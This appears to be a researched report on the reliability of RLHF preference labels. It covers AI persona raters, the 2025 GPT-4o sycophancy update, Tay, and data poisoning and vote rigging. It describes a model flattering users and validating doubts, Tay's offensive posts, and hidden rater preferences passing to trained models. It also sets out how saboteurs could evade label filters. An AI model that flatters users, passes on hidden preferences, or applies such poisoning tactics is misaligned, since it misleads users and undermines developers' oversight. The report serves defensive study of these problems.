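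An AI rater comparing two political answers might therefore respond partly to the names in them. A partisan persona presumably relies on the same associations, which the model learned from text written by a party's opponents as well as its supporters.

### Guessing what a real person prefers

In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) ran a test close to preference labelling. They gave GPT-4 the profile of a real PRISM participant and two chatbot answers, and asked which answer that person had preferred. GPT-4 chose correctly about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On questions from the Pew surveys, it was correct about 64 percent of the time.

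The profile seems to have contributed little to the PRISM result. When the researchers cut it to its least important item, GPT-4 was still correct about 73 percent of the time, probably because it picked the answer most people would prefer. On the survey questions, the same cut lowered accuracy by about five points, so the profile helped a little there.

GPT-4 was more accurate when it reported high certainty, reaching 90 percent on PRISM, but it reported high certainty in only about one case in eight. Human volunteers recruited online, given the same survey profiles, guessed right 63 percent of the time on a sample where GPT-4 was right 62 percent of the time. Since people did about as well as GPT-4, the profiles may be what limits accuracy.

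### What a description leaves out

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured this limit. They calculated how much of the variance in ten datasets of subjective labels, on matters such as toxicity, politeness and irony, the raters' recorded characteristics could explain. These characteristics were mostly basic facts such as age and gender, with attitudes or habits in a few datasets. They explained between 0.5 and 10.6 percent of the variance, and less than 10 percent in all but one dataset. By contrast, a set of characteristics that included attitudes and behaviour explained 72 percent of the variance in how Americans voted for president in 2012.

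This limits any persona prompt because people who fit the same description can disagree. Suppose two conservative retirees from Ohio rate the same answer 2 and 5. A prompt that says only "conservative retiree from Ohio" is identical for both, so the AI rater has no way to tell them apart. For any one answer,

variance in ratings = variance between descriptions + variance among people who share a description

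A persona prompt can recover only the first part, however capable the model is, though more detailed descriptions can raise the limit. Hu and Collier's figures may also be a little low, because their method ignored combinations of characteristics, such as age mattering more in one party than in the other.

The groups can differ substantially even when the limit is low. If two equally large groups are evenly split overall between answers A and B, the share of variance that party explains is the square of the gap between the groups. If 66 percent of one group and 34 percent of the other choose A, the gap is 32 points and party explains only about 10 percent of the variance. The 50-point gap in the minimum-wage example explains about 25 percent. An AI rater could therefore fail to predict individuals and still get each group's average right, and the pooled preference depends on those averages.

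In practice, models fall short of the limit. Hu and Collier tested models on survey questions that the characteristics predicted to different degrees. One of the best, a 70-billion-parameter model, captured 81 percent of what a simple statistical model could explain. When the limit was below 10 percent, even the best models often captured nothing. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), raters' politics were only weakly associated with most of their labels for posts about US elections, which suggests that political content doesn't always raise the limit.

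Personas may be better at predicting opinions about policy. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, given detailed personas of real people, tracked the average answers to 133 survey items fairly well but explained only 4.4 percent of the individual variation around those averages. About half of that variation came from particular people reacting to particular questions. The model recovered 13.4 points of this part on ten questions about support for policies, compared with 0.4 points on 29 other questions.

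### Stereotypes of a group

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested whether AI raters reproduce the ratings of whole groups. They compared 23 open models with 971 people who had rated texts for offensiveness, politeness or intimacy. Without a persona, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. The table shows the offensiveness results for tuned models given a persona, with all figures on a scale from 0 to 1.

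| Group | Group's average rating compared with all raters | Shift in the AI rating caused by the persona |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

The personas exaggerated the real difference between Black raters and others, and produced a difference for women, who actually rated almost exactly like everyone else. A tuned model's ratings were less like those of real Black raters when it was told to judge as a Black person than when it had no persona. Personas brought base models' ratings closer to those of real raters for every group. Larger models matched people better overall, but personas helped them no more than they helped smaller models.

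The researchers didn't test political personas. Their result for models without a persona also seems to conflict with *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that AI labels do not substantially under-represent particular groups. But Brown and colleagues did find the models somewhat closer to White raters on offensiveness and politeness. They considered the differences small, at around five percentage points, but they combined all non-White raters into one group, which could hide larger gaps.

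*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on partisans. Kang and colleagues used surveys in which Democrats and Republicans judged their own party and the other one, for example on how moral or intelligent its members were. Standard persona prompts, which list facts such as age, education and party, did not reproduce the real differences between the two sides' views. The researchers call this "shallow" imitation, in which the model answers as outsiders imagine a group's members would.

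As an alternative, the researchers used life stories written as interviews, typically nearly 2,000 words long. A base model wrote the stories, a second model filtered out inconsistent passages, and the researchers matched the stories to real respondents by party and other characteristics. This improved the match with people's answers by up to 87 percent. However, the study measured survey answers about the parties, not preference labels. No published study appears to have asked partisan personas and real partisans to choose between the same pairs of chatbot answers.

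### Too much agreement

AI personas also tend to agree with one another more than people do. Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, had Llama 2 imitate six people who had labelled hate speech in tweets about Brexit. Three were Muslims or immigrants and three were researchers with a Western background. Agreement among the six people was 0.35 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is complete agreement. Agreement among the personas was between 0.58 and 0.81, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed.

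The persona of a Muslim migrant matched two of the Western researchers. On a second dataset, about abuse of chatbots, only two of eight personas resembled any human rater, and one of them resembled seven of the eight raters. The model was old, with 13 billion parameters, and was compared with few people. The sample prompt also asked whether a tweet expressed hate "towards Brexit", which isn't what the people had judged, so part of the mismatch may come from the difference in questions.

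Personas can distort a pool by agreeing too much with others in their camp, even if each one chooses the camp's favourite answer. In the minimum-wage example, a pool of real people split evenly between liberals and conservatives chooses the argument for a rise 55 percent of the time. If every liberal persona chose that argument and every conservative persona rejected it, the share would be 50 percent. With beta at 0.1 and a starting model that argues each side equally often, the tuned model would then argue for the rise 50 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent using the real people's labels.

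Bhattacharyya (2026) found in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* that more detailed descriptions made personas behave more alike and failed to preserve disagreement within human subgroups.

### When a language model writes the personas

Detailed descriptions of real people are expensive to collect and raise privacy problems, so developers may have a language model invent the details. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about a million personas and six open models. The simplest personas contained only age, sex, race and state, in combinations drawn from US census data. A model then added facts such as income and occupation, followed by subjective details such as party and hobbies. For the most elaborate personas, the model wrote a free description.

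The researchers had the personas vote in the 2024 presidential election. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote and played the personas, those based only on census data came closest to the real result. Each addition of detail moved the vote to the left, until the Democrat won every state. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections also moved left, even though the results were probably in the models' training data. The more elaborate personas also preferred greener cars and humanities degrees, and chose the film *La La Land* over *Transformers*.

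A developer could thus match its personas to the census and still get a skewed pool. If invented details made one in five conservative personas in an evenly divided pool rate like liberals, the share of labels favoring the minimum-wage increase would go from 55 to 60 percent. With the same settings as before, 98 percent of the tuned model's responses would then argue for the increase.

Kang and colleagues also used language models to write their long life stories, but they partly avoided this problem. They matched the stories to real respondents by party, so the model's political lean could not change the party balance. They also used base models to avoid the uniform and often liberal voice of tuned models.

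An AI rater can also pass on preferences that nobody asked it to express. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found that an AI rater's hidden preference can reach another model through preference labels alone, even when the answers the rater compares are unrelated to that preference. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that this can also happen through an AI rater's scores during reinforcement learning, but only in some of the settings they tested.

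### Where persona ratings help

Persona ratings help find labels that depend on the rater's point of view. If a label flips when the AI rater switches from a liberal persona to a conservative one, a developer could have real liberals and conservatives rate that pair of answers. A label that stays the same is weaker evidence that people agree, because personas disagree less than real partisans do.

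Personas can also add variety when they don't need to represent real people, such as when a developer wants a wider range of objections to a draft answer. When personas are meant to predict people's actual ratings, Hu and Collier recommend first checking, on a sample of human labels, how much of the variation in ratings the raters' characteristics explain. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that personas probably help least on questions where people's answers vary little, because the model's default answer is already a good guess.

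The evidence doesn't support using personas to replace a group missing from the rater pool. A company with no conservative raters can't tell whether its AI conservatives are accurate or caricatured, because it has no real ratings to compare them with. Occhipinti and colleagues likewise warn against using such prompts instead of recruiting people from the group. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on people's actual labels worked better than describing those people in a prompt, but a developer would first have to collect the labels that the personas were meant to replace.

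## Whether bad feedback has changed systems in public use

In April 2025, users' votes helped make ChatGPT overly flattering, apparently without any attacker. In 2016, hostile users corrupted a Microsoft chatbot through conversation rather than votes. The table sorts these and other cases by what people intended and by whether they influenced the system through preference labels.

| Case | Intent | Were preference labels the route? | Effect |
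| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tay, 2016 | Hostile | No, users talked to the chatbot | Offensive posts within hours |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Sincere | Partly, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes | Flattery, until OpenAI withdrew the update |
| Contractors using AI, 2026 | Careless | Possibly, along with written work | None shown |
| Contractor choosing the worst answers, 2026 | Hostile, with no stated political aim | Yes | None shown |
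| Rigged votes in chatbot rankings | Hostile, but simulated | Only if a developer trains on the votes | Changed rankings in simulations |

### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter in March 2016. Within hours it was repeating racially and politically charged remarks, and it eventually produced its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". Neowin adds that users could tell Tay to repeat what they had written, which accounts for some of the hateful posts. Microsoft took Tay offline and apologised.

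Tay could repeat a message on command without any change to the model. The posts it composed itself might mean that it had learned from its users, or only that it was responding to provocative questions. The incident shows that people will organise to corrupt a public chatbot, even for no obvious reward. It provides little evidence about preference labels, because nobody was rating Tay's answers. Later chatbots such as Meta's BlenderBot 3 asked the public for ratings, which gave hostile users a second way to attack them.

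### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, then spent about 24 hours restoring the old version.

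OpenAI's training combines several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

For example, suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.3 above a flattering one, while a new signal, users' votes, scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If the main signal has 90 percent of the weight and the votes have 10 percent, the frank answer leads by 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.22. With beta at 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the tuned model would be frank 90 percent of the time. If the main signal's weight drops to 60 percent and users' opinions stay the same, the flattering answer leads by 0.02 and the model would be frank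 only 45 percent of the time.

A thumbs-up isn't strictly a preference label, because the user judges one answer without comparing it to another. But it affects training in a similar way, and the simulated attacker in LLM Hypnosis used such votes. OpenAI mentions no attacker, and votes from people who sincerely enjoy agreement would be enough to explain the behavior it describes.

It is less clear how much the votes contributed to the problem. OpenAI describes its findings as an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Neither account includes the votes or the weights, so outsiders can't rerun the training with the new signal left out.

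OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before the full release. It judged the results partly by those users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and their choices between answers, measures close to what the update had been trained to improve. The results looked good, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. It later called this decision "the wrong call". None of its pre-release tests specifically measured flattery. A political slant that users enjoyed could pass the same kind of trial. OpenAI has since said it will test for flattery and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release.

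### Contractors who used AI to do the rating

After reporting on Project Lily, Cox spoke to three contractors who worked on various OpenAI projects. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted to using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the three worked for Mercor, which told Cox that it forbids contractors from using language models and removes anyone it catches. OpenAI declined to comment.

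Reviewers have to catch offenders by judgement. An internal document tells them to look at the overall pattern of someone's work rather than use AI-detection software, which it calls unreliable. They watch for repetitive words, too many dashes and suspiciously fast work. These signs are more useful for written critiques than for ratings, because a choice between A and B has no wording to examine. A contractor who copies a chatbot's choice and waits a minute before clicking may be very hard to catch.

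The contractor who admitted to this wanted "a little boost" with joyless work, so it looks like carelessness. Cox doesn't report how many of the affected tasks were ratings, or whether any model changed as a result.

Still, raters who rely on a chatbot could do more damage than raters who click at random, which barely weakens a majority. Suppose 55 percent of raters prefer answer A, but a tenth of all raters stop reading the answers and consult the same chatbot, which always picks A. The share for A rises to 59.5 percent. With the same settings as before, the tuned model gives A 98 percent of the time instead of 88 percent. Pofcher and colleagues found that language models agreed more with liberal raters than with conservative ones, so hidden AI use might push labels to the left, though nobody appears to have measured whether it does.

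The contractor who sometimes chose the worst answers on purpose comes closer to data poisoning. This person, whose labels went to commercial developers, told Cox that "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse". But the contractor didn't mention a political aim, and a single anonymous account isn't enough to establish whether the labels passed quality checks or affected a model.

### Rigged votes in chatbot rankings

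*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) studied false votes by adding them to about 1.7 million past votes from Chatbot Arena's public records, without touching the live site. Chatbot Arena hides the models' names until the user has voted, but the researchers could recognise a chosen model's answers more than 95 percent of the time.

In simulations, six of eight one-place moves, up or down, among the top five models took fewer than 1,000 false votes. The other two took 1,236 and 3,125. Lifting the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 false votes. Casting them required about 206,000 comparisons, because most comparisons didn't include that model. Models near the bottom had fewer honest votes, and one of them rose four places with 381 false votes.

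False votes can raise a model's rank even in comparisons that don't include it. The Bradley-Terry formula fits all the scores together, so a vote on two other models can change where a third one ranks. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated 20,000 false votes, roughly 1 percent of the total. Voting in every comparison raised the favoured model by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only in comparisons that included it. When the researchers discarded votes that contradicted the models' past results, even the strictest filter left a gain of six or seven places.

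Careless votes may distort a ranking too. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that a model can move by up to five places when 10 percent of votes are hostile or low-quality.

The live Chatbot Arena site is harder to attack than the simulations suggest. It already had bot detection and limits on use, and its operators were adding logins and further checks while working with the researchers. In January 2025, the operators said they knew of no attempt to rig the ranking.

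Companies can also raise their leaderboard rankings without any false votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models competed in the ranking.

### Whether those votes become training data

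False votes in a ranking can change a model's behaviour only if a developer trains on them. The site's operators have made such training possible. In 2024, LMSYS, the group that started Chatbot Arena, said it would periodically publish 20 percent of its vote data, including the prompts, answers and votes. It also offered early access to developers who "wish to improve their models". Under its April 2026 policy, the site, now called Arena, shares conversation data with developers testing unreleased models, also to help improve them, though this data may not include votes.

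Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Chatbot Arena data. To measure how much such data helps, they trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mixtures with different shares of it, then compared the model's answers to Arena questions with those of Llama 3.1 8B. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5 percent of the comparisons. With 30 percent Arena data it won 42.7 percent, and with 70 percent it won 49.9 percent. Its score on a separate test of general knowledge fell slightly.

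This experiment used the data as example answers, so it doesn't measure the effect of training on votes. Singh and colleagues think developers are probably using Arena data, but they don't show that any company trained a commercial model on the votes themselves.

Someone who rigs a ranking favours one model's answers, whatever the subject. If a company trained a reward model on those votes, it could learn to prefer the favoured model's habits, including how that model handles political questions. The rigged votes could then have a political effect that nobody intended. In the Washington Post's test, different companies' models handled political questions very differently.

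### Why the lack of known cases is weak evidence

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of covert political poisoning of a commercial preference dataset. How reassuring that is depends on how often successful attacks become public. For example, if someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company has suffered such an attack, and half of successful attacks become public, hearing of none there should lower the estimate to 33 percent. If one in twenty become public, the estimate should fall only to 49 percent.

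Small attacks are probably rarely detected. Companies rarely publish their preference data, so outsiders can't look for suspicious labels. Insiders might not recognise them either, since a false label in favour of a higher minimum wage looks the same as a sincere one. GPT-4o's sycophancy was noticed quickly because it affected conversations on every subject, but an attack on a single local controversy would leave nearly all of a chatbot's answers unchanged.

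Outsiders can detect some changes in a model's answers. If the share of a model's answers for A dropped from 88 to 50 percent after a new release, asking the same question about 20 times before the release and 20 times after would reveal the drop roughly four times in five. But the test wouldn't identify the cause, because a company may change much more than its raters in the same release.

A large attack would probably leak, because contractors have been willing to talk to reporters and tipping a close question among 10,000 raters would take at least 900 of them. The lack of reported leaks is therefore somewhat better evidence against a mass campaign than against four people who happen to rate the same obscure question, but it doesn't show that such people exist.

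### What would settle it

Without exposing anyone's private conversations, a developer could publish how many people rated each political subject, the largest share of labels from any one rater or vendor, and how many labels it removed and why. Chatbot rankings offer a partial precedent. LMArena promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to release all the votes behind the public ranking from July 2025, along with the names of the models. Outsiders can use such records to recalculate the ranking and look for strange voting, but they would also need the questions and answers to find a political slant.

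A proper audit would require the labels themselves. The developer would have to record each rater's pseudonym, when they gave each label, what instructions they had, and which models were trained on it. An independent auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement could then examine the labels on political questions that few people had rated.

To measure a suspicious group's influence, the auditor could retrain the reward model without that group's labels. The auditor could then repeat the retraining several times, each time removing instead the labels of a randomly chosen group that had rated the same questions equally often. If removing the suspicious group changed the reward gap on a question by 0.20, while removing a random group usually changed it by 0.02, the suspicious group would have had an unusually large influence on that question.

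A result like this would show that the labels mattered, but a group of sincere raters with unusual opinions could produce it too. Proving poisoning would require evidence from outside the dataset, such as payments or messages in which people agreed how to vote.

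## Whether a hostile rater can be told from a dissenting one

Developers rarely see evidence of a rater's intent, such as private messages or bank statements, so they usually have to judge labels by comparing them with other labels. On political questions, discarding the labels that disagree with most others can remove honest raters with minority views along with dishonest ones.

### How developers look for bad labels

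The simplest check is for the developer to show a rater the same pair of answers twice, perhaps in the opposite order, and count how often the choice changes. This can catch someone who clicks at random, who will contradict themselves about half the time, but not a saboteur who always picks the case against a higher minimum wage. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that dropping inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement on 18.6 percent of prompts, so the check has side effects even as a test of carelessness.

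Developers can also compare each rater's choices with other people's choices on the same pairs, and drop raters who agree too rarely. Coyne contrasts the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, which filtered raters by measures of this kind, with Anthropic researchers who in 2022 chose not to. The Anthropic researchers picked raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and banned only a few whose work was very poor.

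More elaborate methods score a rater's whole record. They first give every rater equal weight and treat the most popular answer to each question as correct. They then score raters by how often they gave that answer, recompute the answers with more weight on the high scorers, and repeat until the scores stabilize. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies a version of this to preference labels and gives more weight in training to the labels it estimates to be reliable. It assumes that each pair has one true preference, which some raters report more accurately than others.

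Another approach looks for suspect examples, regardless of who rated them. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one, and has it predict the labels in the part left out. The developer then removes or reverses the labels that contradict the predictions. Some training methods instead limit how much any label can affect the model, without trying to find the false ones.

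### A filter that removes conservatives

Suppose a pool of raters is 80 percent liberal and 20 percent conservative. As in the minimum-wage example, liberals choose the left-leaning answer, A, 80 percent of the time and conservatives 30 percent. The share of labels for A is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 70 percent, so A is the majority's choice. The developer drops any rater who agrees with the majority less than half the time.

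| Rater | Agrees with the majority | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical liberal | 80% | Kept |
| Typical conservative | 30% | Dropped |
| Saboteur who always chooses B | 0% | Dropped |
| Saboteur who opposes the majority on one question in four | 75% | Kept |

If each rater judges 20 such pairs, the rule removes about 95 percent of the honest conservatives and fewer than 0.1 percent of the liberals. It also misses a more careful saboteur who lies about one subject and sides with the majority on everything else.

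The share for A then rises from 70 to 80 percent. On a closer question, the filter could determine the outcome. If liberals chose A 55 percent of the time and conservatives 30 percent, the full pool would be evenly split. Removing the conservatives would raise the share for A to 55 percent. With beta at 0.1 and an evenly split starting model, the tuned model would then choose A 88 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if it were trained on the full pool.

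A looser rule, which drops only people who side with the majority on fewer than two of the 20 pairs, would remove fewer than one in a hundred conservatives and still catch the saboteur who always chooses B. But the saboteur could get past it by choosing A three times in ten, and the labels would then look the same as an honest conservative's. A saboteur who does this would do no more harm than one extra conservative. A loose filter can therefore limit the harm each hostile rater does, even if it can't identify them, but many hostile raters together would still be a danger.

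Scoring whole records can treat the minority even worse. In the simplest version, a vote's weight is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is how often the rater gives the "correct" answer. A liberal gives it 80% of the time, for a weight of 1.39, and a conservative 30% of the time, for a weight of −0.85. Because the conservative's weight is negative, the method counts a conservative's vote for B as evidence that A is right. This makes sense if the rater has mixed up the two buttons, but not if the rater has a different opinion.

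### Filters tried on real spammers

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested filters on two datasets, the only suitable ones they found among the 22 they considered. Both still included responses from people whom earlier quality checks had marked as spammers. In one, 123 people, including 19 marked as spammers, judged whether 350 conversations were harmful. In the other, 207 online workers, including 40 marked as spammers, answered questions about their jobs.

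Fleisig and colleagues used three common methods to rank the raters by reliability, then removed more and more people from the bottom of each list. The methods often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers. On the workers' survey, no method sorted spammers from honest raters better than keeping everyone. On the harm ratings, two of the three did slightly better than keeping everyone, but only while they removed fewer than a tenth of the raters. The researchers recommend removing less than 5 percent, because removing more moved the average label further from the honest raters' average under every method.

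Most of the spammers answered much as honest raters did. Those who stood out usually repeated the same answer, which made them less random than honest raters, while many filters look for randomness. These spammers were probably trying to finish quickly, so a hostile rater trying to pass as honest should be harder to find.

A filter can estimate raters' reliability better if it is given each rater's group. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated 150 raters, 80 percent in a majority group and 20 percent in a minority. The two groups had different true opinions on some questions. The NUTMEG method estimates a separate correct answer for each group and compares raters only with their own group's answer. Its estimates of each rater's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a standard method that assumes one correct answer for everybody.

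In the example above, this method would keep the honest conservatives from being rated unreliable, since they agree with the conservative majority 70 percent of the time. It would not catch a saboteur who claims to be conservative and always chooses B. That person agrees with the conservative majority every time, so the method would rate them the most reliable conservative in the pool. The spammers in Ivey and colleagues' simulation answered at random, which makes them much easier to separate from a dissenting group.

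### BlenderBot 3 and its trolls

Meta's researchers faced hostile users when they released the chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the public in 2022. Crowdworkers judged 31 percent of a set of users' messages to be poor, and 42 percent of the poor ones to be rude or inappropriate. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) asked how a chatbot could learn from its users when some of them are hostile.

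SafetyMix is a test in which simulated users labelled real chat messages as safe or unsafe. Half were "helpers", who labelled correctly, and half were trolls, who reversed 80 percent of their labels in the standard version. Each user supplied about ten messages, and a small model learned from 200 in total. The table shows how often the model then misjudged new messages. The last column covers trolls who submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and marked them as safe.

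| Defence | No trolls | Trolls who reverse labels | Trolls who pass off unsafe messages as safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspect examples | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspect users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove suspect users, then suspect examples | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove the trolls' data with perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Tracking users helped because trolls tend to troll repeatedly, and ten labels give more evidence about a person than one. But removing suspect users on its own worked less well than removing suspect examples, because it also discarded the correct labels that trolls sometimes gave. Doing both worked best.

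The last column is more worrying for political data, as all three practical defences made the model worse than no defence. Ju and colleagues suggest this happened partly because nobody had labelled such messages correctly, so nothing in the data contradicted the trolls. A hostile rater who is almost alone in rating an obscure political subject would have the same advantage.

The researchers also tried user tracking on 527 messages from real BlenderBot 3 conversations, where it again beat judging each message separately, but the task was to detect bad messages rather than bad ratings. In both tests, they could also say which labels were right. If the helpers had been liberals and the trolls honest conservatives, the same method would have removed the conservatives for disagreeing.

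### When the trolls agree with one another

Ju and colleagues defend against trolls by looking for people who disagree with a model trained on everyone else. In *Learning to love diligent trolls*, Ilagan (2023) points out that this fails if the trolls are consistent and in the majority, because the model learns their answers and the method then flags the helpers. Ilagan argued this from the method's logic but lacked the computing power to test it directly.

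The paper's alternative is to have several people rate each message and then use latent class analysis, which groups messages by which users gave them which labels. It estimates each user's labeling habits without assuming that the consensus is right. Ilagan simulated 50 users, with five rating each of 200 messages. In the most extreme version, 90 percent of users were trolls who reversed 95 percent of their labels. Only about 14 percent of all labels were then correct, so a majority vote of five would be wrong about 98 percent of the time. Latent class analysis still recovered the right labels with high accuracy, because consistently reversed labels are as informative as consistently correct ones once the method flips them back. When the trolls answered at random instead, latent class analysis was much less accurate, and sometimes less accurate than majority voting.

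The method separates messages into two groups but doesn't identify which is safe. Ilagan assumed the larger group was safe because a decent chatbot should produce mostly safe messages. Researchers can't make a similar assumption about political preferences. The analysis might separate raters who consistently prefer the case for a higher minimum wage from those who consistently prefer the case against, but it could not show which group, if either, was lying.

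### Defences designed for preference labels

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested existing defences against label flips that aimed to raise or lower the score of one chosen answer. One defence removed statistical outliers. Another trained a reward model, removed the labels that fitted it worst, and trained again. A third added random noise to the labels and corrected for it afterwards, so that the model depended less on any one label.

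On a dataset of 30,000 pairs about harmful answers, none of the defences had a significant effect. The attack succeeded almost every time with about 90 labels (0.3 percent) flipped. Many of the answers in that dataset were identical or similar, so the false labels probably reinforced one another and did not look like outliers. The noise method worked better on product reviews. With a tenth of the labels flipped, it cut the attack's success rate from 100 percent to about 60 percent for raising a score and 40 percent for lowering one. The researchers ran the language-model test only once.

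They recommend spreading the rating among many people. One public safety dataset has about 330,000 question-and-answer pairs from only 70 raters, so four hostile raters could have supplied nearly 6 percent of it. They also suggest having many people rate each pair and taking a majority vote. This protects the result when honest raters agree, but when they are closely split, a small hostile share can still change it, however many people vote. Voting also discards the disagreement that Ali and colleagues found useful.

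*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026) describes a defence that calculates how much flipping each pair's label would change the direction of training, without identifying which labels are false. In the simplified models the paper analyses, this depends only on how different the two answers are, not on which one the rater chose. The developer estimates the largest number of labels an attacker could have flipped and removes that many pairs, starting with those where a flip would change training most. A gentler version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

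The researchers tested the defence on 160,000 pairs with 30 percent of the labels flipped, which they describe as a severe stress test. They measured how far the resulting model was from one trained on clean data. When the attacker had flipped the most influential pairs, removal cut that distance from 0.155 to 0.018. This is close to a best case, because the attacker and the defence ranked the pairs in the same way. Against an attacker with a particular target, removal combined with a penalty for diverging from the starting model left a distance of 0.118, only 9.3 percent less than the penalty alone. With fewer flips, the defence could do more harm than the attack, because it discards so many honest labels.

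This approach has a political advantage over filters based on agreement because it ignores who gave a label and which side won, so it can't single out conservatives for dissenting. But it may discard much of the evidence about a subject if answers to questions on that subject differ sharply.

### Evidence from outside the disputed labels

A rater's labels on nonpolitical questions can help tell hostility from dissent when the political labels can't. Honest conservatives should agree with liberals about most questions on cooking or code. If a rater disagrees with everyone about everything, carelessness or sabotage is a better explanation than politics. This check is more useful for protecting honest dissenters than for catching saboteurs, because a saboteur with one target can rate the other questions properly.

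Coordinated attacks leave other traces. Twenty new accounts might share a device or a payment address, or make the same unusual choices within an hour, though honest raters may also share a computer or work the same shift. Written reasons can help too, since an honest rater can usually point to something in the answer to explain a choice, but chatbots can now write plausible reasons easily.

Each clue is weak alone because honest dissenters greatly outnumber saboteurs. Suppose a pool has 200 honest conservatives and ten saboteurs, and unusual timing flags 80 percent of the saboteurs but only 5 percent of the conservatives. That is eight saboteurs and ten conservatives, so most of the people flagged would be innocent. If shared accounts were an equally accurate and independent clue, about six saboteurs and, on average, half a conservative would have both flags. A developer could reasonably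 stop using the labels from people with both flags temporarily and question those people. But the clues are often not independent, since people who share an office may also start work at the same time.

### The sincere rater who exaggerates

Some raters who aren't hostile still exaggerate their preferences. Suppose a rater would choose the argument for a higher minimum wage in 60 percent of comparisons when judging each pair on its merits. The rater knows the labels will train a model, so they choose that argument every time. They believe in the cause and may not think of this as lying.

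If 50 raters choose A 60 percent of the time and another 50 choose B 60 percent of the time, the labels split evenly. If ten of the raters who lean towards A start choosing it every time, A's share of the labels rises to 54 percent. With beta at 0.1 and a starting model that gives A and B equally often, the tuned model then gives A 83 percent of the time. These ten raters would do well on a consistency test because they never contradict themselves.

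*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) explains why this works. The Bradley-Terry formula infers how strongly people prefer an answer from how often they choose it, so raters can exaggerate a preference without reversing it. The paper shows that if honest raters always chose the answer they preferred, leaving no strength to exaggerate, RLHF would approach a voting rule that settles each issue separately and gives nobody a reason to lie. This result doesn't cover every set of answers. In the example with three minimum-wage answers, the liberals could win by reversing a single comparison.

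### What it costs to make lying useless

A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever everyone else reports. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that two recent methods are not strategyproof. Both estimate a separate set of scores for each rater before combining them.

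One of the paper's examples has two raters and two answers. Suppose the first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about sources. Answer A does fairly well on both, while B is briefer but has no sources. The method picks the answer with the higher total score.

| Answer | Value to rater 1 | Value to rater 2 | Honest total | Rater 1's false report | Total with the false report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
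| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, A wins. But if rater 1 pretends to dislike sources as much as they like brevity, B wins. Rater 1 gains 0.25 and rater 2 loses 0.5.

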